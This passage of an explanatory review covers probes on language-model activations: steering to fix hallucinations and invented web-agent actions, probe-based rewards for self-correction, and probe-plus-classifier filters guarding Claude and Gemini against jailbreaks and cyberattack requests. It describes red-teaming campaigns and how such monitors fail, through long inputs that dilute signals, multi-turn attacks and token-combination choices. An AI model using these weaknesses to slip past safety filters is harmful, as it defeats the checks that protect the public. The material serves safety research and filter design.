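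"Causal probes", which could use only directions with high capacity, had a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, but they improved the median steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Ordinary probes evidently relied partly on directions that help detection but barely affect the output.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar conflict between detection and steering for truthfulness and sentiment. The study compared directions ranging from a Fisher-style discriminant, which adjusts for covariance, to the plain difference between the group means. The best directions for detection and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In every model, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detection direction was.

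The invented network with two activations illustrates a possible reason. Its Fisher weights were 1 and 4, but the means of the two groups differed by (1, 1). Subtracting (1, 1) from the activations of every faulty output moves their average onto the normal average, and subtracting a multiple of (1, 4) cannot do this. Roy and colleagues already steered with a difference between means, so the choice between these two directions is unlikely to explain their result.

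Later layers can also undo the change. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a direction in the activations identified hallucinations with about 80% accuracy, but removing it did not prevent them because the model rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. The paper compares the model's state to a position in a landscape with separate basins. A small push may not move the state over the ridge into another basin, and later layers then return it to where it was.

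*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a small steering test on models that run the same layers several times. The author tried seven ways of choosing the steering direction, including the probe's weights, the difference between means and three trained adapters. Unlike Roy and colleagues, the author checked that steering reached the output and that stronger steering had a larger effect. Steering changed the answers, but not in the intended way.

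### A web agent that steering did correct

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, had much more success with steering. They studied Qwen2.5-7B as an agent that carries out tasks on live websites. At each step, the agent has to choose from a list of the actions available on the page, but it often invents one instead. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, for example, it tried to type into a search field that was not on the list. The agent invented 32.6% of its 2,071 actions.

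A probe that read the activations before the agent began its reply predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80. The researchers steered the agent with the weights of a probe at a later position, where the agent starts to name the page element. At the best layer and strength, steering turned 85% of invented actions into valid ones but also turned 7% of valid actions into invented ones.

These figures are *r* and *b* in the formula. If the system steers every action without first checking a probe, *d* and *f* are both 1, and the share of invented actions falls from 32.6% to about 9.5%.

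When an agent's prompt lists every valid action, a made-up action is easier to correct than a made-up answer to a trivia question, because steering only has to make the model use the list. Success is also easier to achieve, because any valid action counts, even if it is the wrong one for the task.

The steering vector's effect depended heavily on how the prompt was written. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list and kept the same vector, it repaired only 58% of the invented actions and still spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At the original error rate, about 18% of actions would remain invented.

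### Probes that reward good repairs

The company Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, used probes to train a model to rewrite its own false claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) describe the method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), in *Features as Rewards*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The team applied RLFR to Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, using the kind of long factual answers that Obeso and colleagues had studied.

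To find false claims, the system first uses a localisation probe, which reads each token's activations and marks where each checkable claim begins and ends. A classification probe then reads the activations across the claim and estimates the probability that it is false. If this probability reaches 0.7, the system shows the model the text in a separate prompt, presented as a student's work in which a grader has flagged the claim. The model can maintain, retract or correct the claim, and it writes a short passage that reflects its choice.

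Given 1.1 million false claims, the untrained model maintained 39%, retracted 13% and tried to correct 48%. Only 15% of the attempted corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions, which only require the model to identify what is doubtful, not to supply the right fact.

Two more probes score the repairs during training, one for corrections and one for retractions. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the repair, so the model in training cannot raise its reward just by changing its own activations. The frozen model also checks that the text is readable and specific. Retractions have a lower maximum reward because they are easier than corrections, and the model would otherwise learn to retract more often than correct.

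The reward probes are much cheaper than checking each repair on the web. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search instead would have cost at least $344,000.

In use, the trained model writes 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim. The system picks the most common action among them, then the repair with the highest probe score for that action. It inserts this repair into the answer, often with an opening such as "actually, let me check that", and the model continues from there.

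### Where the 58% reduction comes from

With this procedure, the number of false claims fell by 58%. The table gives the average number of false claims per answer at each stage, calculated from the published results of three runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, before any repairs | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
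| After subtracting successful repairs and adding spoiled claims | 7.4 | 13 |

The repairs themselves account for only 13 of the 58 points. The largest part, 35 points, comes from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of the answer after a few corrections have been inserted. The model also makes slightly fewer claims overall, 59 per answer instead of 64, but this explains only a small part of the drop.

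Much of this effect requires no training. When the researchers combined the original model with the monitoring probes and inserted the model's own repairs, which were mostly poor, false claims fell by about 31%. Training raised the total reduction to about 57% with one repair per claim, and choosing among 32 repairs added only one or two percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples of repairs achieved a 39% reduction in a single run.

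The probes caught 56% of the false claims in the trained model's answers. Of these, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so it replaced about 12% of all false claims with true statements. In one failed repair, the original text named two makers of surgical instruments, one apparently invented and the other a real company in Boston. The model replied that neither had been a prominent manufacturer.

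The probes wrongly flagged only about 2% of the correct claims, but the trained model then retracted or "corrected" almost all of them, so *b* was close to 1. Before training, it had kept 29% to 44% of such claims. The change is probably because the reward rules give the model nothing for keeping a claim. With *b* this high, the system would have spoiled more claims than it repaired if the false positive rate had been above about 6%.

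A bad correction can also disrupt the rest of an answer, which happened in about 3% of cases. In an answer about the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly said it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

The probes also helped choose among repairs without further training of the model. With one attempt, the original model properly corrected or retracted about 17% of caught errors. With 256 attempts, this rose to 34% when the reward probes chose the best one, but only to 22% when the model graded the attempts itself. The activations evidently contained information about repair quality that was missing from the model's grades.

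Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search judged what was true, both to label the probes' training data and to evaluate the final results. Its systematic mistakes could therefore go unnoticed, as could Claude's in the study by Obeso and colleagues. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but do not report how often they agreed with Gemini.

### Correcting predictions in activation space

Steering with a fixed vector pushes every case in the same direction. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) instead compute a new direction for each case. They study world models, networks that predict how an environment will change after an action, so that a robot or other agent can plan ahead. Their world model predicts activations, 384 numbers for each of 196 image patches. It can predict an impossible scene, such as one in which a wall has dissolved. Because it uses each prediction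 as the input for the next, errors accumulate.

The researchers trained a separate network on real sequences only. They added random noise to the activations of the true next state and trained the network to estimate how to remove it. For a prediction *z*, this network returns a vector *s* that points towards more plausible states. The corrected prediction is

*z* + σ²*s*,

where σ is the noise level. The length of *s* also serves as a detection score, with an AUC of 0.80 in Wall and 0.69 in PointMaze, two simulated navigation tasks.

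One correction step reduced the error in the activations by 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze, and improved more than 98% of predictions in both. In longer sequences, the effect of a single correction at the start disappeared immediately, so the system had to repeat the correction at every step. In Wall, repeated correction reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step and 3.5% at the ninth. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test whether the corrections helped an agent plan.

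They explain the modest gains by dividing the error into two parts. One part moves the prediction outside the set of possible states, for example by placing the agent inside a wall, and the network can reverse it. The other part moves the prediction to a different possible state. If the world model places the agent in an open but wrong part of the maze, the scene is still plausible, so nothing in it would lead the network to move the agent. An invented but plausible date of birth is hard to correct for the same reason.

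## Filtering harmful answers from Claude with a probe and a second classifier

Filtering dangerous answers avoids the main difficulty of correcting factual errors, which is finding a better answer. If a user asks for help with a biological weapon, the system can just stop answering. Anthropic has developed such filters for its Claude models, mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

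Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content that language models use to write the classifiers' training examples. The first version used one language model to check the request and another to check the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased compute by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

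*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. A linear probe reads Claude's activations while Claude writes, and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model for a second check. Both classifiers evaluate the answer together with the request, because a harmful answer can look harmless on its own.

### Why the probe costs almost nothing

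A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion weights needs about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many because it has to process the text from scratch.

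*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had measured how much accuracy is lost by saving computation this way. The researchers trained probes and separate classifiers of several sizes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons. In accuracy, the better probes fell between separate classifiers that needed 2% and 9% of the main model's computation. A method that retrained a copy of the model's last layer and reused everything before it matched a separate classifier that needed 25%. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement.

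A probe's performance depended heavily on how it combined its token scores. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, but it did much better when the researchers instead took the highest value of a moving average. Suppose 20 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.95 and the rest score 0.05. The overall average is only 0.068, but a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token passes 0.92 after five harmful tokens in a row.

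The 2026 probe reads all the layers and follows both the user's prompt and the answer, whereas the 2025 probes read one layer and only the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain dangerous information from a model. None of these testers' exchanges had been used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe that read all the layers, and more succeeded against every version that read fewer. Reading all the layers also means the developer doesn't have to pick the best one, which varied widely between the probes in earlier sections.

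### One label for a whole exchange

Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the filter has to decide at every token. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. Suppose two answers open with the same chemistry lesson and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give a probability of about 50% throughout the shared lesson, because half of the answers that begin this way are labeled "harmful". If the filter stops an answer at the first high score, such scores in harmless passages could make it block the harmless answer too.

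It also can't afford isolated mistakes, since a single false alarm anywhere in an answer is enough to stop it.

The first remedy is to average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. These scores are logits, the numbers a probe produces before it converts them into probabilities: 0 corresponds to 50%, −4 to about 2% and 2 to about 88%. If 15 tokens score −4 and one odd word scores 10, the average is

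(15 × (−4) + 10) / 16 = −3.125,

which corresponds to a probability of about 4%. Without averaging, the odd word alone would have produced a probability above 99.99%. A harmful passage whose tokens all score 2 still reaches an average of 2, but it takes time. If the text before it scored −4, the average rises above zero only at the eleventh harmful token. Longer windows therefore delay detection and can dilute short harmful passages. In the tests, performance was best at around 16 tokens and declined with much shorter or longer windows.

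The deployed probe replaces the window with a moving average like the one in the 2025 study, so it stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

The second remedy changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Instead of counting all positions equally, it gives position *t*, with average score *z*ₜ, the weight

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/τ).

The constant τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. The table applies the formula to an invented exchange with three positions. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label.

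| Position | Average score | Weight | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.25% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.25% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 99.5% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Total with equal weights | | | 2.72 | 0.72 |
| Total with the new weights | | | 0.15 | 2.12 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights give a large penalty for the probe's low scores at the start, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. The new weights nearly remove this penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the third position is a false alarm, and the new weights almost triple the penalty for it. A probe that gave low scores everywhere would still be penalized on a harmful exchange. If all three positions scored −4, they would have equal weights and the total penalty would be 4.02.

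Either remedy alone improved the probe, and combining them worked best. The combination also beat a loss based on the highest score so far, and a loss that shifted gradually towards that highest score, like the one Obeso and colleagues used to train their probes on made-up entities. Cunningham and colleagues point out that training on the highest score can be difficult because only one position at a time affects the weights.

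### The cascade

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe follows every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It then combines the two logits:

*z*_final = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier.

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is −0.7. With a threshold of zero, the system would let the answer continue. If the probe's score were 6 and the classifier's were still −4, the final score would be 1.5 and the system would stop the answer.

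On real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂ and a share *f* goes on, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *fc*₂.

Before adding the probe, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two language models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on around 10% of the traffic, so the cascade used on average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as the second model alone. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of the traffic, which lowers the average to about 0.055 times. This agrees with the eightfold reduction they report.

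They also report that the system uses about 40 times less computation than their earlier one, in which a single language model checked every exchange. The probe accounts for only part of this reduction, because a newer second-stage model and more efficient software had already cut the computation for that check to about a third. Anthropic estimates that the complete system would add roughly 1% to the computation used by Claude Opus 4.

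### Why two classifiers beat one

On the 7,000 test exchanges, the probe alone did better than the smaller of the two separate classifiers and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier did clearly better than either alone. Averaging the two separate classifiers helped much less, although it took more compute.

Averaging two classifiers' scores helps more when they make different mistakes. Suppose each classifier gives normal exchanges an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 4, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, either classifier alone misses about 18% of the harmful exchanges. If the two classifiers' deviations from these averages have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the scores lowers the missed share only to about 16%. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls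 to about 6%, because when one classifier gives a harmful exchange an unusually low score, the other is more likely to give it an ordinary one.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores had with each other. This supports the explanation, though they compared scores rather than errors, and two good classifiers should agree on the many exchanges they both classify correctly. The training data can't explain the lower correlation, because the probe's training exchanges came from the same collection. A more likely reason is that the probe reads the activations of a different, larger model.

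The size of the gain is slightly uncertain because the researchers chose the mixing weights for each pair to minimise successful attacks on the test set, which favours pairs over single classifiers. For the probe and the Haiku classifier, equal weights worked nearly as well as the tuned ones, so the tuning probably added little.

The 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues had already found a related effect without averaging. Some cascades did slightly better than their compute-intensive second stage alone, because the first stage removed harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. The researchers had not tested the probes against attackers who look for ways past the weaker first stage, and they warned that the improvement might not hold against such attackers.

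### One serious failure in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues tested the 2026 system with red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can fix it. Participants could earn up to $35,000 by getting the guarded model to answer eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted it as a serious failure if a single method of attack produced answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

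The participants found one such failure in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody found a method that got all eight questions answered at that level of detail. The table compares this with the researchers' earlier systems.

| System | Guarded model | Serious failures | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
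| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system has the lowest failure rate, about 0.5 per 100,000 attempts, compared with 0.9 for the two before it and 1.9 for the first. These rates are based on very few failures. If the new system were only as robust as the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious failures on average, and at most one about 48% of the time. Even at the first system's failure rate, there would be at most one about 12% of the time. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between campaigns, which makes the rates harder to compare. The results are good evidence that the probe did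 not make the filter much weaker, but they do not establish that it made the filter stronger.

The definition of a serious failure excludes attacks that obtain only a few answers. Bounty programmes can also miss what more determined attackers would find. No participant found a method that worked on all the questions against the cascade of two language models, but expert testers outside the programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

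Anthropic argues that probes make a system harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations. The red-teaming did not test this claim separately, since participants attacked the probe and the classifier together. The 7,000 stored exchanges do not settle it either, because the people who wrote them were not trying to evade the probe. The researchers also cut those exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the comparison leaves out very long inputs, which were difficult for the first probes on Gemini.

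During development, the team found that ordinary software bugs elsewhere in the system could let harmful answers through, no matter how accurate the classifiers were.

### How many answers the filter stops

To measure refusals, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in "shadow" mode, where it scored real exchanges but did not act on them. The system flagged 0.05% of the exchanges. Out of a million, the probe would send about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system would flag about 500.

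Almost all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The paper does not report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful and the system caught all of them, 100 of the 500 flags per million exchanges would be correct and 400 would be false alarms.

Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The drop is only about 32% when measured against the researchers' own version of the first-generation system, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The cascade of two language models refused 0.036%, so the new system would stop about 140 more exchanges per million than the cascade, but with an eighth of the computation. The filters may not account for all of these differences, because each rate comes from a different period or a different guarded model, and users of a newer model may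 ask different questions.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users receive the false alarms. In the tests on stored exchanges, the researchers set every classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. At that setting, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, though the researchers don't report how many more. A chemistry student could therefore face a much higher false positive rate than someone who uses Claude to write emails. The second stage should remove some of these flags, but the probe still contributes 55% of the final score.

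### Probes in later Claude models

Anthropic has since applied the same design to cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model, with stricter safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for the general public. A probe screens all of Fable's traffic and escalates everything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The verdicts of the probe and the language model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. The first stage of the January system looked specifically for jailbreak attempts. Recognising a topic is a simpler task, but it leaves the second stage to distinguish attackers from the many people who do legitimate security work.

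On most interfaces, the system now passes a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. A user with a harmless request still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This makes false alarms less disruptive, so Anthropic accepts more of them on Fable 5.1 than on Claude Opus 5 as a safety margin.

In outside tests of Fable 5.1, the company Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without obtaining a working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers obtained one with the help of a second, weaker model. Another company, Gray Swan, built an automated attacker that extracted useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. These tests covered the safeguards as a whole, so they don't measure how much the probe contributed.

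The number of false alarms depends strongly on the rules a filter enforces, as Anthropic's biology safeguards show. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that new rules and a retrained classifier later reduced biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The announcement does not mention a probe. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again described a temporarily wider safety margin, this time for cybersecurity, while the company worked on false positives.

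Anthropic also uses probes to select traffic for study. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of Anthropic's cybersecurity filters on requests to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic collected these requests with "monitoring linear probes" and then graded them with a language model. Probes can find relevant requests among a very large number of others with little computation, but the resulting sample contains only requests that the probes flagged. If the filter's own probe misses the same kinds of request that the monitoring probes miss, the test will overestimate the share that the filter blocks.

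## Screening cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's filter, which also uses Claude's answer, these probes use only the request to predict whether the output will be harmful. They can flag a request before Gemini writes anything, but they may also flag requests that Gemini would have refused.

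### Attacks and harmless questions about security

Many harmless requests look like preparations for an attack. A programmer may ask Gemini to search code for vulnerabilities, and a student may ask how intruders broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Kramár and colleagues call such requests "hard negatives". A probe that reacts only to words such as "exploit" would flag many of them. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short hard negatives.

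The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 conversations that start harmlessly and become attacks over several turns. The researchers also list hard negatives as part of the training data but do not count them separately. None of the training inputs was long.

The researchers chose each probe's threshold on a separate validation set, which contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks. The ordinary prompts in this set were unrelated to coding, while those in the test set were all coding requests, which are easier to mistake for attacks. The researchers made the sets differ so that every test would involve a distribution shift.

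The largest shift was in length, with the long test inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, close to the most that Gemini accepts. To make them, the researchers padded a short request with code from public repositories. In the harmful versions, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Other tests used multi-turn conversations and disguised attacks.

Some of the test sets were also small. The researchers excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they contained a request that also appeared in the short training data. Nearly all the published error rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that only 231 remained for the test. The rates for harmless multi-turn conversations similarly suggest a set of 61.

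### Ways to combine token scores

Each probe reads the activations of every token at a layer halfway through the model but must produce a single score for the whole input. The simplest method is to average the token scores. If 20 harmful tokens in an input of 900,000 score +5 and the rest score −0.1, the average is still about −0.1. Raising it above zero would take more than 17,000 harmful tokens.

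Taking the highest value of a moving average, as in Anthropic's 2025 study, avoids this dilution. If the harmful tokens in the example are consecutive, the score is almost +5.

An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network. From the result it computes a relevance *s* and a value *v* for each token, and its output is the weighted average

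*A* = Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)*v*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

The probe normally has ten "heads", each with its own way of computing relevance and value, and adds up their outputs.

Attention works well on short inputs, but a long input can dilute the signal. Suppose the harmful tokens have a relevance 5 higher than the others, so each counts exp(5) ≈ 148 times as much. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the 20 harmful ones get 75% of the total weight, and the output is about +3.7. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the same 20 tokens get only 0.3%, and the output is −0.08. A relevance gap large enough for all the training examples can therefore be far too small for a long input.

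To remove the dilution, Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum. Their "MultiMax" probe adds up the highest token value from each head, so harmless tokens around an attack cannot lower the score, no matter how many there are.

The probe that the researchers selected for further tests computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. In the example, a window entirely within the harmful passage reaches +5.

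None of these methods requires the system to go back over earlier tokens. For an attention head, the average after a new token is

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + β(*v*ₙ₊₁ − *A*ₙ),

where β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. The system stores only the current average and the total weight for each head. For the selected probe, it stores the last ten tokens' scores and the highest window average so far.

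### Dilution and chance peaks

A maximum has the opposite weakness, because every additional harmless token is another chance for a high score by accident. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed, with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 4. About one harmless token in 48,000 then exceeds the threshold. At least one such token appears in 2% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens, but in practically all harmless inputs with 900,000.

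Averaging over ten tokens reduces the standard deviation to about 0.32, so the same threshold is 13 standard deviations above the mean and a false alarm is practically impossible. Averaging helps less on real text, because neighbouring tokens are often about the same subject, so their scores rise together.

Both failures appear in the results. The table gives the error rates of the main probes on short and long inputs.

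| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum per head, 10 heads | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Maximum per head, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
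| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

The probes perform similarly on short inputs, so testing only on those would not reveal how badly some of them do on long ones. The mean linear probe misses 99.13% of long attacks, and the maximum probe with 20 heads flags 82.14% of harmless long inputs. The selected probe misses 3.03% of long attacks and flags 1.23% of harmless long inputs.

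In Kramár and colleagues' results, the plain attention probe flagged none of the harmless long inputs and missed 87.88% of the attacks. This points to dilution, although they write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs.

Multi-turn attacks remained a problem even with the windows. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them, compared with 63.32% for the mean linear probe. The moving average missed only 5.41%, but it also flagged 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

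The comparison may understate how well linear probes can perform, because the researchers had tuned their training procedure for probes with at least ten times as many weights. On 12 public classification tasks with another model, Gemma 2 9B, their linear probe reached a median AUC of 0.814, while a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. Better training might therefore improve the linear results on short inputs, but it would hardly help the mean probe on long ones, where 20 harmful tokens would need very large scores to shift the average.

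### Training on long inputs

The direct remedy for a distribution shift is to train on the new kind of data. An attention probe trained partly on long inputs missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long inputs, so the architecture can handle long inputs when the training data include them.

Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. If a model has 4,096 activations per token and stores each in two bytes, an input of 900,000 tokens takes up about 7.4 gigabytes at one layer. The full set of long inputs did not fit in the memory of the researchers' chips, so they built a system that kept loading and unloading data. The selected probe did nearly as well without any long training data.

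The researchers also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it generated about 2,500 designs. Early on, it produced a version of the maximum per head. Its final design also uses each head's lowest value and performed about as well as the selected probe. However, the scores that guided the search counted errors on some long inputs, so this result is weaker evidence that a design can handle long inputs it was not developed for.

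### A single error score

To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combined their error rates into one number. False alarms on ordinary inputs have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. The published results match the formula

(50*F* + 5*M* + 2*H*) / 57,

where *F*, *M* and *H* are the average rates for these three kinds of error across the test sets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests, this gives

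(50 × 0.5% + 5 × 11.5% + 2 × 16.9%) / 57 ≈ 2.04%.

| Classifier | Ordinary inputs flagged | Attacks missed | Hard negatives flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 11.5% | 16.9% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 19.0% | 9.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 1.0% | 16.5% | 9.1% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5% | 29.3% | 20.1% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean | 0.8% | 58.8% | 9.8% | 6.18% |
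| Flagging nothing | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8.77% |

The last row, which is not in the study, shows that a filter that lets everything through would have a weighted error of only 8.77%. The probe's weighted error of 2.64% therefore does not mean that it is right 97% of the time. By this measure, the linear probe with a moving average, at 8.63%, was barely better than no filter, and the maximum with 20 heads, at 38.14%, was far worse.

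Kramár and colleagues tested a variant of their selected probe that uses the maximum instead of rolling means after training. It had a weighted error of 2.50%, better than Flash Lite but worse than Flash and Pro. These results do not support their statement that the variant outperforms all the language models. Elsewhere they describe the best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits the results better. The probes also cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

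Many of the differences are uncertain. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The wide error bars for the probes show how much the result would change with another 100 starts, while those for the language models show the uncertainty due to the limited number of test cases. The selected probe clearly outperformed the mean linear probe, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51% of simulated repetitions.

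The small test sets add uncertainty that the probes' error bars don't include. On long attacks, for example, the selected probe missed 7 of 231 (3.03%) and Flash missed 14 (6.06%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How the weights move the threshold

The weights also determine how readily a probe flags a prompt. Only ordinary prompts and short attacks were available for choosing the threshold, so only the weights for false alarms (50) and missed short attacks (5) mattered. Raising the threshold is therefore worthwhile as long as each percentage point of false alarms it removes adds fewer than ten points of missed attacks.

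The ten-to-one weighting of false alarms over missed attacks applies to their rates, and harmless requests are far more common than attacks. If 1 in 10,000 requests were an attack, one percentage point of false alarms would affect about 10,000 times as many requests as one point of missed attacks. Under this weighting, missing one attack would then be about 1,000 times as bad as flagging one harmless request.

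In an earlier version of the study, missed attacks had a weight of only 1. The researchers raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. They published both sets of results, which show how strongly the weight affected the choice of design.

| Error rate of the selected design | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
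| Harmless long inputs flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |

With the higher weight, the design missed about half as many short attacks but flagged more than three times as many ordinary prompts. The weights also affected the choice among the 100 trained probes, which may account for part of the change.

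The ranking changed as well. Under the earlier weights, the selected design had a weighted error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The language models had no adjustable threshold, so their decisions were the same under both sets of weights, while the probes could be tuned to reduce whichever errors the formula penalised most. Whether a probe or a language model is the better filter therefore depends partly on how an operator weighs the two kinds of error.

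With a false positive rate of 0.7%, the selected probe would flag 7,000 of every million harmless coding requests. Anthropic's complete system flagged 0.05% of traffic, but most of that traffic was probably easier to distinguish from attacks than coding requests are.

### Asking Flash about the doubtful cases

A cascade can remove some of these false alarms. In the version tested on Gemini, the probe decides when its score is very low or very high, and Flash alone decides the cases in between. Anthropic's system instead combines the scores of both classifiers.

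The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone when Flash decided about 8% of cases. Kramár and colleagues also give this share as about 3% for the same setting and do not explain the difference. They report that a cascade can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

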